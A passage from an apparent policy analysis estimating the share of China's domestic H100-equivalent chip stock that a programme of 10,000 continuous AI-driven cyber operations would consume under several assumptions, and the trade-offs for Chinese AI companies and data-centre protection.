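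Suppose China ran a large programme of 10,000 cyber operations around the clock, each as demanding as the median Zero Energy run. The programme could complete 5.7 million runs in a year. The table shows how much of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China it would use. Rented foreign chips are left out because their owners could cut off access in a crisis.

| Assumption | H100-equivalents needed | Share of China's domestic stock |
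|---|---|---|
| Each operation uses 5.5 H100s | 55,000 | 3% |
| Chinese chips and software need five times as much capacity | 273,000 | 15% |
| Harder targets need ten times as much computing | 545,000 | 30% |
| Both | 2.7 million | 150% |

China appears to have enough chips for the first two rows. The government might not need Huawei's chips for the first, since CSIS counts 790,000 Nvidia A800 and H800 chips that reached China before American controls stopped their sale. Buyers included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, so the government would have to take capacity from companies that need it. In the last row, the programme needs more chips than the country has, so giving it priority wouldn't help. The 10,000 operations and the multipliers are assumptions, and the table doesn't show what the Chinese armed forces run.

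Giving the programme priority would also slow the country's AI companies more as the programme grew. Losing 3% of the country's chips would hardly affect them, but losing 30% would force them to serve fewer customers and run fewer experiments, which could delay the next model. The Astra results suggest that falling a generation behind might hurt the military more than the extra instances would help it. The United States would face the same choice, but it could run the 545,000-chip programme on about 4% of its chips.

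A small reserved programme is easier to protect than a nationwide system. Clancy and Naugle point out that data centres have become military targets, citing Iran's use of drones against them. China could move a few thousand chips to guarded sites or spread them among several sites, but it could not hide the millions it might need to protect every organisation round the clock.
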